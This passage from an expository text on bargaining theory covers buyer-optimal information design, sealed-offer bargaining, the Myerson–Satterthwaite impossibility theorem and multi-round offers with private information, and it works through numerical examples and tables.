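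The buyer does much better if he learns only whether v is above 0.618. His estimate of v is then 0.809 with probability 0.382, and 0.309 otherwise. The seller earns 0.309 on average whether she asks 0.809 or 0.309, so she may as well ask the lower price and always sell. The buyer then gains 0.191 on average, more than the 0.125 he would get if he knew v exactly.

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, work out the best possible signal for the buyer. He decides by comparing the price with his estimate of v, so all that matters about a signal is how often it produces each estimate. The estimates must average 1/2, and they can't be more spread out than v itself. Under the best signal, the probability that his estimate is at least p is

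q/p, for every price p from q up to a maximum B.

The seller earns p × q/p = q at every price in this range. In the uniform case, q is about 0.204 and B about 0.87. At a price of 0.4 she would sell 51 per cent of the time, and at 0.8, 25 per cent of the time, but neither price would earn her more than 0.204. She asks 0.204, and the buyer always accepts.

| What the buyer learns about v | Price | Chance of sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
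|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Whether it is above 0.618 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| The best signal | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Its exact value | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

To prove that no signal does better, Roesler and Szentes start from an arbitrary signal and let π be the seller's profit at her best price under it. Since no price earns more than π, the chance that the buyer's estimate is at least p cannot exceed π/p. They then replace the signal with one that reaches this limit at every price up to some maximum, chosen so that the estimates still average 1/2. The new estimates are no more spread out than the old ones, so some signal can produce them. The seller still earns π, but can now do so by asking π and selling every time. Any sales previously lost now take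 place, and the buyer gets the gains from them. The buyer's best signal is therefore the one of this form with the lowest π. The lowest possible π is 0.204, because anything lower would require the estimates to be more spread out than v.

The buyer's signal helps him only because it makes higher prices less profitable for the seller. It doesn't improve his decision, since he buys no matter what he learns, even when v turns out to be 0.1 and he has paid twice what the good is worth to him.

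### When the seller cannot see the signal or misjudges it

The seller has no reason to prefer the low price, because she would earn the same by asking 0.87. The buyer would then get nothing. Roesler and Szentes in effect assume that she chooses the price the buyer prefers.

*Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (Libgober 2026) shows how fragile this is. If the seller thinks high estimates even slightly more likely than the buyer does, she strictly prefers to ask 0.87. Libgober therefore looks for the signal that serves the buyer best when the seller may hold any belief within a given distance of the buyer's. The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At a distance of 0.1, for example, the seller may put the chance of an event at 50 per cent when the buyer puts it at 29 per cent. To stop her from doubling the price, the buyer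 must then keep the true chance of an estimate that high to at most 29 per cent, whereas 50 per cent would be low enough if they agreed.

Under the new signal, the buyer's lowest estimate, which is also the price, has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−η), where η is the permitted distance. This minimum is about 10 per cent when η is 0.1. The buyer pays more than he would without the disagreement, but the sale is still certain if the good is always worth selling.

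The buyer also needs the seller to know which signal he chose. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies a buyer who pays for his information in private. If he expected a price of 0.204, he would not pay for the signal in Roesler and Szentes's model, because he would buy whatever it showed. But a seller who expected him to stay uninformed would ask 1/2. When information is free, there are several equilibria, which both sides rank in the same order. If information is costly, the outcome approaches the worst of these as the cost shrinks towards zero.

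### When the seller may be informed too

Giving the seller information about the buyer's value can also help the buyer. Suppose again that the buyer knows his limit, which is 150 with a probability of 80 per cent and 100 otherwise. A seller who knows only these odds asks 150, which earns her 120 on average and leaves him no gain. Now suppose 100 such buyers are split into two groups, and the seller can see which group her buyer is in. The first group has all 20 low-limit buyers and 40 high-limit buyers, and the second has the other 40 high-limit buyers. In the first group, prices of 100 and 150 earn her the same, so she can ask 100 and sell to everyone. In the second she asks 150. Her average profit is still 120, but the buyers now gain 20 on average and every buyer makes a purchase.

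Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris showed in 2015 how far such sorting can go when the buyer knows his value. Kartik and Zhong combine their result with Roesler and Szentes's and extend both. With v evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a cost of zero, the seller gets at least 0.25 if the buyer knows v exactly, and at least 0.204 if he knows only part of it but more than she does. If the information can take any form, including information that only the seller has, her minimum is zero. In each case, any division of the gain is possible under some arrangement of information if it gives her at least this minimum, leaves the buyer no worse off than without a sale, and adds up to at most 1/2. The most the buyer can get is therefore 0.25, about 0.30 and 0.50 respectively. He can get the whole gain only if the seller knows something about his value that he doesn't.

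Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, reach a similar result for a buyer and seller who begin equally ignorant and may then receive any private signals. If the good is worth 100 or 150 with equal probability, the seller can earn anywhere from about 100 to 125 on average, and the buyer can gain up to 25. Some of these outcomes are wasteful. In one, the seller asks 125 and the buyer accepts only 80 per cent of the time, so on average she earns 100 and he gains nothing. She does not ask 120, because he would take that as a sign that the good was worth only 100.

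Such pessimism is hard to defend if the seller knows no more than the buyer does. Kartik and Zhong avoid this by giving the two sides imperfectly related signals, so that the seller's price could reflect something she knows. Their construction satisfies the stricter requirements of sequential equilibrium. But if the buyer's beliefs don't respond to the price, the seller's minimum goes back up to 0.204.

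In these examples, the good was always worth selling. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) drops that assumption and studies how much value any procedure can guarantee when each side may know something that affects the other's value. If neither side has any information, they can trade at a price halfway between their two average values whenever the buyer's average is higher. The good then goes to the side that values it more on average, which secures at least half of the value that perfect knowledge would allow. Guaranteeing a share of this value is a weaker standard than guaranteeing a share of the gains from trade. With a cost of 1/2 and v evenly spread between 0 and 1, for instance, the two sides keep 80 per cent of the possible value even though they realise none of the gains. If the seller receives even a slightly informative signal, in some cases no procedure can guarantee any fixed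 share of the value. If only the buyer is informed, the guaranteed share falls gradually as he learns more.

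## Simultaneous sealed offers, and what no procedure can achieve

When both values were secret and one side named the only price, the two sides realised 75 per cent of the possible gains, whichever made the offer. They can do better if both name a price. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a procedure in which the seller writes down an ask and the buyer a bid, without seeing each other's figure. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the good and the talks end.

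Suppose again that the seller's cost, s, and the buyer's value, v, are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that each side knows only its own.

### How much each side exaggerates

If the seller raises her ask, a, by one cent, she gets half a cent more whenever the bid is higher than that, because the price is the midpoint. But she loses the sale if the bid was only just high enough, and with it a gain of a − s. Suppose the buyer's possible bids are evenly spread up to a highest bid, B. At the best ask, the two effects balance:

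½(B − a) = a − s, so a = (2s + B)/3.

If the seller's possible asks are evenly spread upwards from a lowest ask, A, the same reasoning gives the buyer's best bid, x:

½(x − A) = v − x, so x = (2v + A)/3.

The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so B = (2 + A)/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so A = B/3. Together these give B = 3/4 and A = 1/4, and therefore

- the seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4;
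- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

A seller whose cost is zero asks 0.25, and one whose cost is 0.6 asks 0.65. Sellers exaggerate less as their costs rise, because they have fewer possible sales on which to earn the extra money. Sellers with costs above 3/4 never sell, since no buyer bids more than 3/4. Buyers with values below 1/4 never buy.

The bid reaches the ask only if v − s is at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.517 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off. If the buyer's value had been 0.7, he would have bid 0.55 and they would have traded at 0.533.

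The two sides trade in 9 cases out of 32. Their combined gains average 9/64 (about 0.141), or 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Each side gets 0.070 on average, compared with 0.083 for the proposer and 0.042 for the responder when only one of them names a price.

Sealed offers do better than a single offer because they lose only the smaller gains from trade. A seller who makes the only offer asks 0.5 if her cost is zero, so she misses a joint gain of 0.49 when the buyer's value is 0.49. If her cost is 0.9, she asks 0.95 and may sell to a buyer whose value is 0.96, for a joint gain of only 0.06.

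### The same procedure has many equilibria

The sealed-offer game also has equilibria in which the two sides do worse. If the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price. They can also settle on a single price, such as 1/2. Sellers with costs below 1/2 then ask 1/2, buyers with values above 1/2 bid 1/2, and the others name prices at which no trade is possible. Trading at 1/2 realises 75 per cent of the possible gains. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) notes that Leininger, Linhart and Radner found two families of equilibria in 1989, with average gains ranging from zero to 9/64.

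The choice of equilibrium matters just as much when the two sides know more. If both know that the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 1, they can agree on any price between 0 and 1, because each side does best by naming the price it expects the other to name. If only the buyer knows his value, any price in that range can still be an equilibrium, but they always trade at a price of 0 and almost never at a price of 1. If neither side knows the buyer's value, they can settle on any price up to its average, 1/2, and always trade. Sealed offers allow full efficiency in all three cases, although they do not guarantee it. When both sides have private information, even the best equilibrium is not fully efficient.

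### What counts as a procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether any other procedure could do better, including those with several rounds of offers, a mediator, lotteries or fees. They used a result called the revelation principle to consider all possible procedures at once.

A mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure by asking each side in confidence for its value, working out what a side with that value would have done in the equilibrium, and carrying out the result. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if its value were different, so the original behavior would not have been an equilibrium. The mediator therefore gets honest answers and the same outcomes. For the sealed offers above, the mediator would order a trade whenever v − s is at least 1/4, at a price of (v + s + 0.5)/3. This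 rule already accounts for how much each side would have exaggerated in its sealed offer, so neither side needs to exaggerate to the mediator.

It is therefore enough to study procedures in which both sides report their values and meet three conditions:

- Incentive compatibility: each type does best by reporting honestly, provided that the other side is honest too.
- Voluntary participation, also called individual rationality: each type expects at least as much from taking part as from staying away.
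- No subsidy: the seller receives no more than the buyer pays.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies when the buyer's and seller's values are independent and each can fall anywhere within a range. If the two ranges overlap, so that a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no procedure that meets the three conditions is ex post efficient.

### Why the gains would have to be paid out twice

Ausubel and colleagues give a short proof that starts from a procedure with a mediator. Whenever v is above s, the good changes hands, the buyer pays s and the seller receives v. Each side gets the whole gain, v − s. The buyer has no reason to lie, because his report affects only whether he gets the good, and he wants it exactly when v is above s. The same is true of the seller. But the mediator pays out v and takes in only s, so each trade costs the mediator v − s, the whole gain from the trade.

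A cleverer procedure cannot avoid this cost. Let U(v) be the expected gain of a buyer with value v. Under any efficient procedure he gets the good whenever the seller's cost is below v, which happens with probability v. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount, ε, could report v instead of the truth and would gain an extra ε whenever he got the good. To keep him honest, the procedure must give him at least εv more than a buyer with value v. Applying the same argument in reverse shows that it cannot give him noticeably more than that. Adding up these steps from zero gives

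U(v) = U(0) + v²/2.

U(0) cannot be negative, because a buyer with a value of zero would then stay away. The buyer's gain must therefore average at least 1/6, the average of v²/2. By the same reasoning, the seller's gain must also average at least 1/6. Together they would need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so someone else would have to supply at least the other 1/6.

The mediator can recover some of the loss through entry fees if even the least eager types expect to gain from taking part. Suppose the seller's cost still runs from 0 to 1, but the buyer's value is evenly spread between 0.8 and 1.8. Efficient trade then creates an average gain of 0.80, and the generous mediator loses the same amount on average. A buyer with the lowest value and a seller with the highest cost each expect to gain 0.32, so the mediator can charge each side a fee of 0.32, which reduces the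 loss to 0.16. If the buyer's value runs from 1 to 2 instead, the mediator loses 1 on average and can charge each side 0.5, so the fees cover the loss exactly. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the ranges no longer overlap.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the smallest subsidy as

∫ F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt,

where the integral runs from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost. F_S(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and 1 − F_B(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is above it.

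The theorem also covers procedures that take time. If both sides discount at the same rate, with δ = 0.9 per round, a certain sale three rounds late is worth as much to them as a 72.9 per cent chance of the same sale today. Ausubel and colleagues use this equivalence to extend the theorem to repeated offers, so longer haggling can turn lost sales into delayed ones but can't remove the loss.

### The best that any procedure can do

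Marginal revenue, which explained the monopolist's price, also shows how much of the gains from trade a buyer and seller can keep when both have private information. As before, including a buyer with value v brings in only 2v − 1. Including a seller with cost s costs 2s, because the procedure must then pay more to sellers with lower costs. A procedure can pay for itself only if 2v − 1 is at least 2s on average across its trades, so v − s must average at least 1/2.

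If the two sides traded whenever v was above s, the gain per trade would average only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gains raises this average with the least loss in total gain. If they give up all gains below t, the remaining ones average t + (1 − t)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when t is 1/4. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, the two sides trade exactly when the gain is at least 1/4, so no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure gives a higher total gain for these distributions.

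A broker who controls the trade and maximizes her profit would sacrifice more of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that she should offer the good to the buyer for s + 1/2 and offer the seller v − 1/2, so they trade only when v − s is at least 1/2. The broker earns 1/24 on average, and half the possible gains are lost.

| Procedure | They trade when | Chance of trade | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Share of possible gains |
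|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller names the price | v is at least (1 + s)/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s is below 1/2 and v above it | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Sealed offers, best equilibrium | v − s is at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/128 | 9/128 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Profit-seeking broker | v − s is at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/48 | 1/48 | 1/12, including the broker's 1/24 | 50% |

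Incentive compatibility requires honesty to be optimal only against an honest opponent, so each side's best strategy may depend on what it believes about the other. A stricter version requires honesty to be optimal whatever the other side does. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) points out that if, in addition, no trade may leave either side worse off and no money may enter or leave, a fixed price is the only kind of procedure left. In the uniform case, the best fixed price is 1/2, so the stricter requirement reduces the achievable share from 84 to 75 per cent.

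The share also depends on the distributions. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) reports that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that for some distributions it can't secure noticeably more. The guarantee rises to about 72 per cent if the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that, among buyers who would pay at least a given price, the proportion who would refuse a slightly higher one never falls as the price rises. If each side has only two possible types, the guarantee is 8/9. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price alone can secure half when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

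### Refusing a deal that both sides know is worthwhile

Sealed offers reach the 84 per cent only if the two sides stop bargaining after a failed attempt. In the linear equilibrium, each side can infer the other's cost or value from the price it names. If a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.517 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.483, both can then work out that a trade would create 0.2, but the rules forbid it. Ausubel and colleagues put the probability of missing a worthwhile trade in this way at 7/32, or about 22 per cent. In another 50 per cent of cases, the buyer's value is below the seller's cost, so they are right not to trade.

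The buyer and seller could ignore the rules and agree on 0.5. But if they expected to do this, they would have a reason to exaggerate more in their sealed offers, since they could still trade if those offers failed. Their original strategies would then no longer be an equilibrium.

One side may want to abandon the procedure even before the offers are opened. A seller with a cost above 3/4 knows she will not sell, and a buyer with a value below 1/4 knows he will not buy. In 7 cases out of 16, at least one of them is in this position and has good reason to suggest a different procedure. A separate problem is whether bargainers who cannot commit to stopping can still approach the benchmark by making repeated offers.

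### When full efficiency is possible

If only one side has private information, only that side has to receive the whole gain, so the procedure needs no subsidy. One way to do this is to let the informed side make the single offer.

When gains from trade are certain, efficiency is also possible, even if both sides have secrets. If costs run from 0 to 1 and values from 1 to 2, a fixed price of 1 suits everyone, and nobody has to report anything. But a seller who sets the terms herself may prefer a higher price. In *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024), bargaining weights determine how much each side's gain counts in the choice of procedure. If the gap between the ranges is small, the outcome is efficient only when the weights are similar. Once the gap is large enough, the weights affect only how the two sides divide the gains. For costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and values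 spread over a range of the same width, this requires a lowest value of at least 2. A seller with a cost of 1 then loses more by risking the sale than she could gain from a higher price.

When only the costs of delay are secret, the two sides again know that they should trade. If the good is worth nothing to the seller and 100 to the buyer, they can trade at 50 immediately, however patient either of them is. The theorem therefore does not explain strikes or long disputes when both sides' valuations are known, though the two sides may still delay if the procedure lets them hold out for a better price.

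The theorem also assumes that values can fall anywhere within their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where they can't: the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with equal probability. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 always leads them to trade in that case. If every value in between had even a tiny probability, perfect efficiency would be impossible. But a price of 2 would still realise nearly all the gains, so a slight departure from the theorem's conditions need not make much practical difference.

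### Two types on each side

Matsuo examined this exception further in *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms* (1989). Suppose the seller's cost is c_L or c_H and the buyer's value is v_L or v_H, with c_L < v_L < c_H < v_H. They should trade unless her cost is high and his value is low. Let p be the probability of a low cost and q the probability of a high value.

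A buyer with the high value could claim to have the low one. He would then get the good only from a low-cost seller, and would pay at most v_L. To keep him honest, the procedure has to leave him at least p(v_H − v_L). For the same reason it has to leave a low-cost seller at least q(c_H − c_L). The other two types can be left with nothing. Efficient trade is possible if the gains cover these payments, which simplifies to

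p(1 − q)(v_L − c_L) + (1 − p)q(v_H − c_H) ≥ pq(c_H − v_L).

Suppose a rug costs the seller 0 or 8 and is worth 2 or 10 to the buyer. If all four figures are equally likely, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 1.5, so some gains must be lost. Under the best procedure, the two trades that would create a gain of only 2 take place with probability 5/6, which preserves about 95 per cent of the gains. If the low cost and the high value each had a probability of 40 per cent or less, the condition would hold and no gains would be lost. Low-cost sellers and high-value buyers, who can profit by misstating their figures, would then be rare enough for the other trades to fund the payments that keep them honest.

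Schottmüller uses a general version of this condition to show that bargainers can gain by knowing less about their own values. In the uniform case, suppose the buyer learns only whether v is above 1/3 and the seller learns only whether s is below 2/3. If both are true, they trade at 1/2. The gains average 0.148, or 89 per cent of the maximum, compared with 84 per cent when each knows its own value exactly. Some trades are mistakes, such as one between a seller with a cost of 0.6 and a buyer with a value of 0.4, but the extra worthwhile trades more than make up for them. With up to four signals for each side, the share rises to 97.5 per cent.

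A mediator can remove the remaining loss by making what one side learns depend on what the other has already learned. In a procedure that Piero Gottardi and Claudio Mezzetti call shuttle diplomacy, the mediator goes back and forth between two initially uninformed sides and tells them a little more on each visit.

### Related secrets and attitudes to risk

The theorem applies only when the two values are independent. If they are related, a mediator can use one side's report to test the other's. In the rug example, suppose a buyer with the high value thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the seller's cost is low, while a buyer with the low value thinks the chance is 40 per cent. The mediator requires any buyer who claims the low value to take a bet, in which he wins 20 if the seller's cost is high and loses 30 if it is low. An honest buyer breaks even on average. A buyer who falsely claims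 the low value loses 10 on average, which is more than he could save by lying. The mediator can use a similar bet to keep the seller honest.

Ausubel and colleagues credit Thomas Gresik, and Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, with showing that efficient trade may be possible in such cases. But the bets can be far larger than the sale. In this example, a buyer might lose 30 over a rug worth 2 to him. The scheme works only if he does not mind the risk and cannot walk away after losing.

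Attitudes to risk can also make efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that both sides care only about their average gains in money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that people want the good more as they become richer, and find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect their preferences too strongly. In a later version, they add that it is also possible if risk aversion, or the effect of wealth on what people will pay, is strong enough.

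### When the total is known but the right deal is not

Most negotiations involve several terms at once. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, give an example in which Alice has four rugs to sell to Bob. Each rug costs her 0 or 8 and is worth 2 or 10 to him, and each of the four combinations of cost and value occurs exactly once. Both know this, but for any particular rug Alice knows only her cost and Bob knows only his value.

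They should trade three of the rugs, leaving out the one that costs Alice 8 and is worth 2 to Bob. Those three cost her 8 in total and are worth 22 to him, so both know that the total gain is 14. But neither knows which rug to leave out.

If they negotiate over each rug separately, no equilibrium is efficient. Two of the rugs cost Alice nothing, and to sell both at once she can't ask more than 2 for either. She prefers to ask more, sell the one Bob values at 10, and lower the price of the other later.

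The outcome changes if Alice and Bob can name prices for whole packages. Alice can offer her two free rugs plus either of the others for 15. Bob picks the package worth 22 to him, and each of them gains 7. Alice does not need to find out which rugs he likes, because it is in his interest to choose the right package himself. With alternating offers, she will ask for somewhat more than 15. The exact price depends on the discount factors, but every equilibrium is efficient.

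*Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) adds laboratory experiments to the theory. The assumption of a known total is more realistic than it looks, because when there are many independent items, the good and bad matches tend to average out and both sides can estimate the total fairly accurately. However, Jackson and colleagues find a technical problem when there is even slight uncertainty about the total. Wasteful equilibria reappear, supported by the extreme conclusions that players draw from unexpected offers. These equilibria disappear if players occasionally make random mistakes, because an unexpected offer may then be just a mistake.

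### Who owns the good at the start

In the theorem, one side owns all of the good. The conclusion changes if the two sides begin as partners. Suppose two people own shares r and 1 − r of a firm, and their values for the whole firm are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The person who values the firm more should buy the other out, which creates an average gain of 1/6 whatever the shares are.

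A partner with half the firm and a value near 1/2 doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling. Exaggerating their value would help if they sold and hurt if they bought, so keeping them honest costs less. The same calculation as before shows that the two partners together need an average gain of at least

1/12 + (r − 1/2)².

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that sharing ownership more evenly can remove the inefficiency. For example, two partners might own shares r and 1 − r of an asset, with each partner's private value for the whole asset drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Giving the asset to the partner who values it more creates an expected gain of 1/6. For both partners to take part and report their values truthfully, their combined expected gain must be at least 1/12 if they own equal shares, and at least 1/3 if one of them owns everything, as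 in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Efficiency is therefore possible without an outside subsidy if r is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

Loertscher and Marx show that when the two ranges overlap, the partners need equal bargaining weights as well as divided ownership. A partner with more weight will choose terms that bring them more money but prevent some worthwhile trades, much as a monopolist does. The ownership shares do not need to be equal.

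With two different assets, whether efficient trade is possible also depends on who owns them and whether they are complements, meaning that the pair is worth more than the two assets separately. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) lets each agent have one private value for each asset and another for the pair. If one agent owns both assets and they are complements, efficient trade is impossible. The assets should stay together, so the agents face the original problem of a single good. If each agent owns one asset, complements make efficiency possible, because either owner may be willing to pay more for the other asset than its owner needs to give it up.

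The results are reversed for substitutes, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Efficiency is then possible for some distributions of the values if one agent owns both assets, but impossible if each agent owns one. The result for a single owner also requires that the pair can be worth less than one of the assets alone, as might happen with patents that have high maintenance fees. Such an owner can be better off after giving one asset away, which makes her easier to bring into the deal.

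## Two rounds of offers with secrets on one side or both

If the seller can make a second offer, the buyer may refuse a price he would be willing to pay, hoping for a lower one, and she has to decide what his refusal means. Fudenberg and Tirole studied this problem in a game where each side has at most two types. The seller names a price and, if the buyer refuses it, names another. If he refuses again, the talks end.

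### Why buyers with higher values accept earlier

Suppose a buyer can pay 1.2 today or 1 next round, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the good is worth 3 to him, he gains 1.8 by buying today or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by waiting, so he is indifferent. If it is worth 2 to him, he gains 0.8 by buying today or 0.9 by waiting, so he waits. The price cut is the same in both cases, but a buyer with a higher value loses more from the delay.

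Cramton (1984), in *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining*, shows that some version of this rule holds under any procedure. The chance of a trade, discounted for delay, never falls as the buyer's value rises and never rises as the seller's cost rises.

For a seller who makes offers, Cramton gives a short proof that does not depend on what she will do next. Let W(v) be the gain that a buyer with value v expects from the next round onwards if he refuses today's price, p. If he accepts p, then

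v − p ≥ δW(v).

Now take a buyer with a higher value, v′. The first buyer could have refused and then done whatever the second would do. He would have paid the same prices, and his gain would have been smaller by v′ − v if he ended up with the good. So W(v) is at least W(v′) − (v′ − v). Putting this into the first inequality and adding v′ − v to both sides gives

v′ − p ≥ δW(v′) + (1 − δ)(v′ − v).

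The last term is positive, so the buyer with the higher value strictly prefers to accept. A refusal can therefore never make the seller more optimistic about the buyer's value. *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities* (Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole, 1987) calls this successive skimming. After any series of refusals, the seller's belief is her original one with the values above some point removed. When there are only two types, some high-value buyers may be indifferent and refuse, so a refusal may only lower the probability she gives to a high value.

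The proof relies on discounting. If each round instead costs the buyer a fixed fee of 0.1, waiting one round for a price cut of 0.2 gains him 0.1 whatever the good is worth to him, so the seller can't use delay to tell buyers apart. Hwang (2025) finds that under fixed fees, gradual price cuts work only if the buyer is risk-averse. In a game with a limited number of rounds, the seller raises her price over time if the two sides can't leave, and they never make a deal if they can.

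### When only the buyer has a secret

Suppose the good costs the seller nothing and is worth 3 to the buyer with probability q and 1 otherwise. Both discount factors are 0.9. *Bargaining with Binary Private Information* (Dilmé, 2024) solves a general version of this game, and the numbers below follow from its conditions.

The last round is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the seller asks 3 if she thinks the probability of a high value is above 1/3, and 1 if she thinks it is lower. She never asks less than 1 in either round, because both types of buyer would accept 1.

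In the first round she has three options worth considering. She can ask 1, which both types accept.

She can also ask a little more and come down to 1 if the buyer refuses. A high-value buyer who expects a price of 1 next round will pay up to the price that satisfies

3 − p = 0.9(3 − 1),

which is 1.2. Compared with asking 1 at once, she gets 0.2 more from a high-value buyer and loses 0.1 on a low-value buyer, who now buys a round later. The two effects balance when 0.2q = 0.1(1 − q), so q has to be at least 1/3 for this to pay. Fudenberg and Tirole called a seller who follows this price path a tough seller, although she gives way in the second round.

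Finally, she can ask 3 in both rounds. This cannot work if q is below 1/3, because she would ask 1 after a refusal, and high-value buyers would wait for it. If q is above 1/3, high-value buyers can't all accept 3 in the first round. The seller would infer from a refusal that the value was 1 and ask 1 next, so any high-value buyer could gain 1.8 by refusing. They can't all refuse either. The seller would learn nothing and ask 3 again, so a high-value buyer would have done better to accept a first price of 2.99.

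In equilibrium, just enough high-value buyers accept the first offer that a buyer who refuses has the high value with probability 1/3. At q = 0.5, for example, 50 of every 100 buyers have the high value. If 25 of them accept, 25 of the 75 remaining buyers have the high value. The seller is then indifferent between asking 1 and asking 3. After an opening price of 3, she asks 3 again. High-value buyers therefore gain nothing in either round, so they are indifferent between accepting and refusing the first offer.

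If she had opened at 2.5, the same number of buyers would have accepted. After a refusal, she would have asked for 1 just often enough to make high-value buyers indifferent between buying at 2.5 and waiting. Any opening price between 1.2 and 3 therefore produces the same number of first-round sales, and 3 is the most profitable.

Holding out at 3 earns her 3.15q − 0.15 on average, and opening at 1.2 earns her 0.9 + 0.3q. The two are equal when q is 7/19, or about 0.368. She therefore

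- asks 1 and sells at once if q is below 1/3;
- asks 1.2 and then 1 if q is between 1/3 and 0.368;
- asks 3 in both rounds if q is above 0.368.

The table compares this with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| q | Possible gains | Price of a single offer | Gains from a single offer | Prices over two rounds | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Gains over two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
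| 0.20 | 1.40 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.70 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.2, then 1 | 1.005 | 0.63 | 1.635 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 3 | 1.50 | 3, then 3 | 1.425 | 0 | 1.425 |

At q = 0.35, the second round benefits the buyer and raises the total gains, because the seller cannot keep herself from lowering her price to 1. At q = 0.5, it only delays some of the sales she would have made anyway. The share of possible gains that the two sides realise drops from 96 per cent just below q = 0.368 to 58 per cent just above it. The seller earns the same on either side of this threshold, so almost the entire loss falls on high-value buyers who could have bought at 1.2.

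None of this happens when both sides have the same information. If both know the value, or if neither does and the buyer is risk-neutral, they trade in the first round and the seller gets the whole gain, as with a single offer.

### When waiting becomes more expensive

Fudenberg and Tirole asked how the chance of breakdown and the willingness to make concessions depend on the cost of bargaining, the size of the gains and the number of rounds. They concluded that common views about these effects were suspect and had to be checked in each particular game.

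Cramton notes that Fudenberg and Tirole showed that a player could do better when delay hurt him more, in a game with two rounds and private information. In Rubinstein's game with complete information, greater harm from delay leaves a player worse off, as is commonly expected.

In the example above, impatience can help a high-value buyer by making a moderate price more profitable for the seller than holding out. When q is 0.4, the seller holds out at 3 and the buyer gains nothing. She earns 1.11 this way, compared with 1.02 from opening at 1.2. Now suppose the buyer's discount factor falls to 0.7 while hers stays at 0.9, and both know this. A high-value buyer who expects a price of 1 next round will now pay up to 3 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 today. Opening at 1.6 and coming down to 1 earns the seller 1.18, so she does that instead of holding out, and the high-value buyer gains 1.4.

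In the same one-sided game, a higher cost of delay never helps the seller, because she picks the best of three options and none of them becomes more valuable.

### When there is more to gain

Larger gains from trade can also make agreement less likely. Suppose q is 0.4 and both discount factors are 0.9 again, but the high value is 2 instead of 3. The seller asks 1, always sells, and the two sides realise the full gain of 1.4. If the high value rises to 3, the possible gains increase to 1.8, but the seller holds out for 3. Six in ten buyers never buy, and the realised gains fall to 1.11.

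Raising the low value makes a certain sale more attractive to her. With values of 1.5 and 3, for example, she would ask 1.5 and sell at once. Raising the high value instead makes her more tempted to gamble.

### When there are more rounds

Dilmé extends the game to any number of rounds. The seller needs a higher q to hold out at 3 as the number of rounds increases. The threshold is 0.333 with one round, 0.368 with two and about 0.40 with three, and it approaches 1 as more are added. For any given q, she will therefore give way if there are enough rounds.

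Before that happens, extra rounds can steadily reduce the realised gains. At q = 0.5, the gains are 1.5 with one round, 1.43 with two, 1.35 with three and 1.07 with six. The seller asks 3 every time, and high-value buyers accept a few at a time. With six rounds, half of all sales take place in the last one. With seven rounds, she opens at 1.2 and then asks 1, so the talks finish in two rounds and realise 1.95 of the possible 2.

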